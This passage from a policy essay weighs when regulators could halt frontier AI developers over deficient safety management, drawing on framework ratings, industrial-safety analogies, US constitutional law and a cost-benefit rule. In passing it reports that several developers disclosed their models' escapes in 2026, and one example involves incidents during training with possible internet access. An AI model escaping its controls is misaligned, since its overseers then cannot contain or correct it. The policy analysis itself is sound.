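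Ayobami thinks AI regulators could standardise risk levels much as the Federal Reserve standardised stress tests for banks. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks designed the scenarios for their own tests. Afterwards the Federal Reserve set common scenarios but let banks use their own models to estimate the effects. Until AI regulators standardise risk levels, they could act on failures that anyone can recognise, such as having no framework, skipping a required test, or ignoring a written demand.

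### How many developers would fail

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

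The table combines these scores with the Future of Life Institute's grades for the nine companies in its index. The last column gives a gap that the institute identified and an inspector might cite.

| Company | Overall grade | Governance grade | Framework score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | 34% | Danger thresholds not quantitative |
| OpenAI | C | C | 33% | Leaders can override the safety advisory group |
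| Google DeepMind | C | C- | 20% | Unclear who can halt a deployment independently of top executives |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | 21% | No mechanism for auditing its framework |
| Z.ai | D- | F | Not scored | No published framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | Not scored | No published framework |
| xAI | F | F | 16% | Crossing a danger threshold does not affect release decisions |
| DeepSeek | F | F | Not scored | No published framework |
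| Mistral | F | F | Not scored | No full published framework |

How many companies would fail a Seveso-style test depends almost entirely on how strict the test is. The directive requires an SMS to cover audit, and seven of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero for internal audit. An SMS must also cover how major hazards are identified, and none of the 12 scored above 10 per cent for having a process to find risks it did not already know about. If missing any one element were enough to fail, at least seven companies would fail, and perhaps all 12.

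If the only test for a halt were whether a company had a full framework, the four companies in the table without one would fail, and xAI might too, because its thresholds are not binding. If a halt also required that the company had ignored an inspector's written demand, probably none would fail, because no regulator is publicly known to have inspected a frontier developer and set deadlines for it to correct problems.

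A rule that halted AI work over any deficiency in safety management would be unusable. European authorities closed only 0.6 per cent of Seveso sites over four years, and no government is likely to close every frontier developer at once. A workable rule would set a few minimum requirements, give each company time to meet them, and halt work only at companies that did not.

The ratings could not serve as that test, because Stelling and colleagues checked only whether companies had made written commitments. They did not assess whether the commitments were good or whether companies kept them, so a company that promises a lot and does little would score well. They give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although it had promised to share its test results. They also assessed Anthropic's policy before the company weakened its promise to pause.

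Raters disagree, too. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta at 21 per cent and Google DeepMind at 20, while the AI Lab Watch project gave them 5 and 20. They measured different things, so both could be right, but a court would not accept a halt that depended on which rating an official had chosen. The Future of Life Institute's grades average the judgements of seven experts, and the institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI.

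### A threat the company believes

The longer a developer takes to correct the fault, the more a halt costs it, whereas the fines in current AI laws are small compared with its revenue. But the larger the company, the more customers a halt would hurt, and the less likely a government is to order one. A developer that expects the government to back down has little reason to fear a halt order.

The best answer is a partial halt, such as Anthropic's proposed ban on further deployments, which would leave existing products on sale. The company would still lose the early release that may have tempted it to skip the tests. A regulator could credibly threaten this against even the largest developer, much as the FAA capped Boeing's growth without closing its factories.

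The regulator also needs enough staff to inspect corrections and lift the order, and AI regulators have far fewer experienced inspectors than the NRC. Developers and politicians will resist every halt, with some justification, if they expect a two-week correction to wait six months for an inspection.

### Concealment, rivals and politics

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclosed their models' escapes in 2026. If each disclosure had risked a halt, their lawyers might have advised them to say less. The best reply to this objection is to let a company keep operating if it reports a problem and corrects it on time, as the FAA does. OpenAI and Anthropic also support legal protection for whistleblowers. Neither measure is foolproof. StarFlite's managers allegedly falsified training records for five years.

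Strict rules can also protect the companies that already lead. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Khan similarly argues that the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's plan could become a barrier for start-ups just as they reach the frontier. High thresholds reduce this problem. Anthropic's would cover only companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research.

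A halt could increase the danger if customers moved to a worse-managed rival. To prevent this, the regulator would have to apply the same test to every company that sells in its market, including foreign ones. An American regulator could do this for deployment, but it could not stop DeepSeek from training a model in China.

The fear of falling behind China is therefore a stronger objection to halting training than to halting deployment. It is also stronger for a long halt, such as Peach Bottom's two years, than for a short one. Anthropic chose to delay its next training run by at least six weeks, which suggests that it did not expect to lose its position over a short pause. The objection is weaker when the deficiency concerns security, because rivals may steal the models if the developer cannot protect them.

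Officials could use the power to punish a company they dislike or favour one they like. The June order against Anthropic, which gave no details of the government's concern, shows that officials do not need an AI law to act without explanation. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned 17 days earlier that a government with no settled process would improvise under pressure and overreach. A statute could at least set limits, and Anthropic's list of options includes allowing the agency to act only on specified violations, requiring it to treat equally capable models alike, and making it sue for a remedy instead of ordering one. But a fixed list of violations will miss any failure its drafters did not foresee.

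### Due process

The US Constitution generally requires notice and some kind of hearing before the government deprives a company of its property. In an emergency, the hearing can come afterwards. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors immediately stop surface mining that posed an imminent danger, partly because the operators could get a prompt review.

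That precedent would help a government facing an imminent AI danger, but it applies less well to a management deficiency, because a regulator that gives a developer from January to April to close its investigations has had time to hold a hearing. The safest design would therefore allow an immediate halt followed by a quick hearing when danger is imminent, and require the hearing first when the problem is an uncorrected deficiency.

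A law must also give fair notice of what it forbids. A developer could argue that "seriously deficient" is too vague to follow, especially while experts disagree about good practice. A written demand largely solves this problem, because a company told to close 12 named cases by 30 April cannot claim that it did not know what the regulator wanted.

### The free-speech question

A developer could also invoke the First Amendment's protection of speech, which a federal appeals court applied to computer source code in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Publishing a model's weights arguably resembles publishing code, and customers might claim a right to receive the model's answers. If a court agreed, an order not to release a model could count as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs, which courts rarely allow.

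Prior approval would be the most vulnerable of the four positions to a First Amendment challenge. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that the censor must bear the burden of proof and that a court must decide promptly. Wasil and colleagues would instead place the burden of proof on the developer.

The government would answer that it is regulating what a system does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function, not any ideas it expressed. By the same reasoning, a ban on training models in an insecure environment should be fairly easy to defend.

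A finding about management may be safer here than a finding about danger. A finding that a company failed to close its investigations doesn't depend on the content of a model's answers, as a finding that the model explains how to make a weapon would. This advantage shrinks if the deficiency is a failure to test for dangerous answers, but even then the order would be about the missing test.

Disclosure rules are also open to legal challenge. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they handle categories such as hate speech. Developers could cite that case against compulsory risk reports, although test results are more factual than a definition of hate speech.

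### A decision rule

A regulator can compare the harm a halt is likely to prevent with what it costs. It should halt the work if

q × r × L > C

where q is the chance that the deficiency finding is right, r is the monthly risk of catastrophe that the halt removes if it is, L is the loss from the catastrophe, and C is the monthly cost of the halt to everyone affected.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the finding is right and that, if it is, the halt would remove a 0.1 per cent monthly risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. At $13 million a life, that loss equals about 77,000 deaths. The halt would prevent an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $600 million a month, and would be worthwhile if it cost less.

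C is society's loss from a halt, not the developer's lost revenue. If a customer switches to an equally good rival, the developer loses a sale but society loses very little. Society may lose much more than the product's price if the customer is a hospital with no substitute.

For the developer with 12 uncorrected incidents, all of which happened during training or testing, the calculation might look like this:

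| Order | Monthly risk removed | Expected loss prevented | Monthly cost | Worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training or tests with possible internet access | 0.10% | $600 million | $300 million | Yes |
| No training at all | 0.11% | $660 million | $900 million | No |
| No release of the next model | 0.02% | $120 million | $100 million | Just |
| Withdrawal of all products | 0.03% | $180 million | $3 billion | No |

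Stopping all training prevents $60 million more in expected losses than the narrow order but costs $600 million more. Withdrawing the company's products is even worse, because the finding is about training and customers depend on the products every day. If the assessor had instead found that the safeguards on those products did not work, withdrawing the products might remove a risk of 0.6 per cent a month. That would prevent $3.6 billion in expected losses, so withdrawal would be worthwhile even if it cost $3 billion.

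The rule also shows the value of a quick hearing. Suppose the narrow order would last three months, but a hearing after two weeks could establish whether the finding was right. There is a 40 per cent chance that the hearing would end a pointless halt two and a half months early, which saves an expected 0.4 × 2.5 × $300 million, or $300 million. If the law allows a halt before a hearing, the regulator would do best to stop the work at once and hold the hearing as soon as possible.

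The least reliable number is r, which nobody can estimate precisely. If every risk in the table were ten times smaller, none of the orders would be worthwhile. If every risk were ten times larger, every order except withdrawing the products would be worthwhile. Much of the disagreement between supporters of fines and supporters of licensing is probably about r, even when they argue about law or innovation.

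### What the rule leaves out

A halt may only postpone risk, though the rule treats it as removing risk. Withdrawing a dangerous product for a month prevents the harm it could do in that month. Pausing a training run prevents accidents during the run, but if the company resumes with the same weak tests, the dangerous model arrives later. The benefit of halting training therefore depends heavily on whether the restart conditions make the company fix the deficiency.

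The rule also leaves out how halting one company affects others. A halt would be more valuable than the calculation suggests if it led other developers to improve their safety management, and less valuable if it led them to hide incidents or sent customers to a less careful rival. Nobody has measured any of these effects for AI.

A halt would mostly hurt the company and its customers, while a catastrophe could kill people who had never used the product. A developer that considered only its own gains and losses would stop too late, which is a reason not to leave the decision to the company. Delay also harms people who are hard to count, such as patients who would have benefited from a treatment the next model might have helped find.

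If L includes the death of everyone, almost any risk above zero would justify almost any halt, and the chance that the finding is right would hardly matter. An official who chose L and r after learning which company was involved could reach whatever answer was convenient. A regulator using such a rule should therefore publish its method for estimating both numbers before it has a case to decide.
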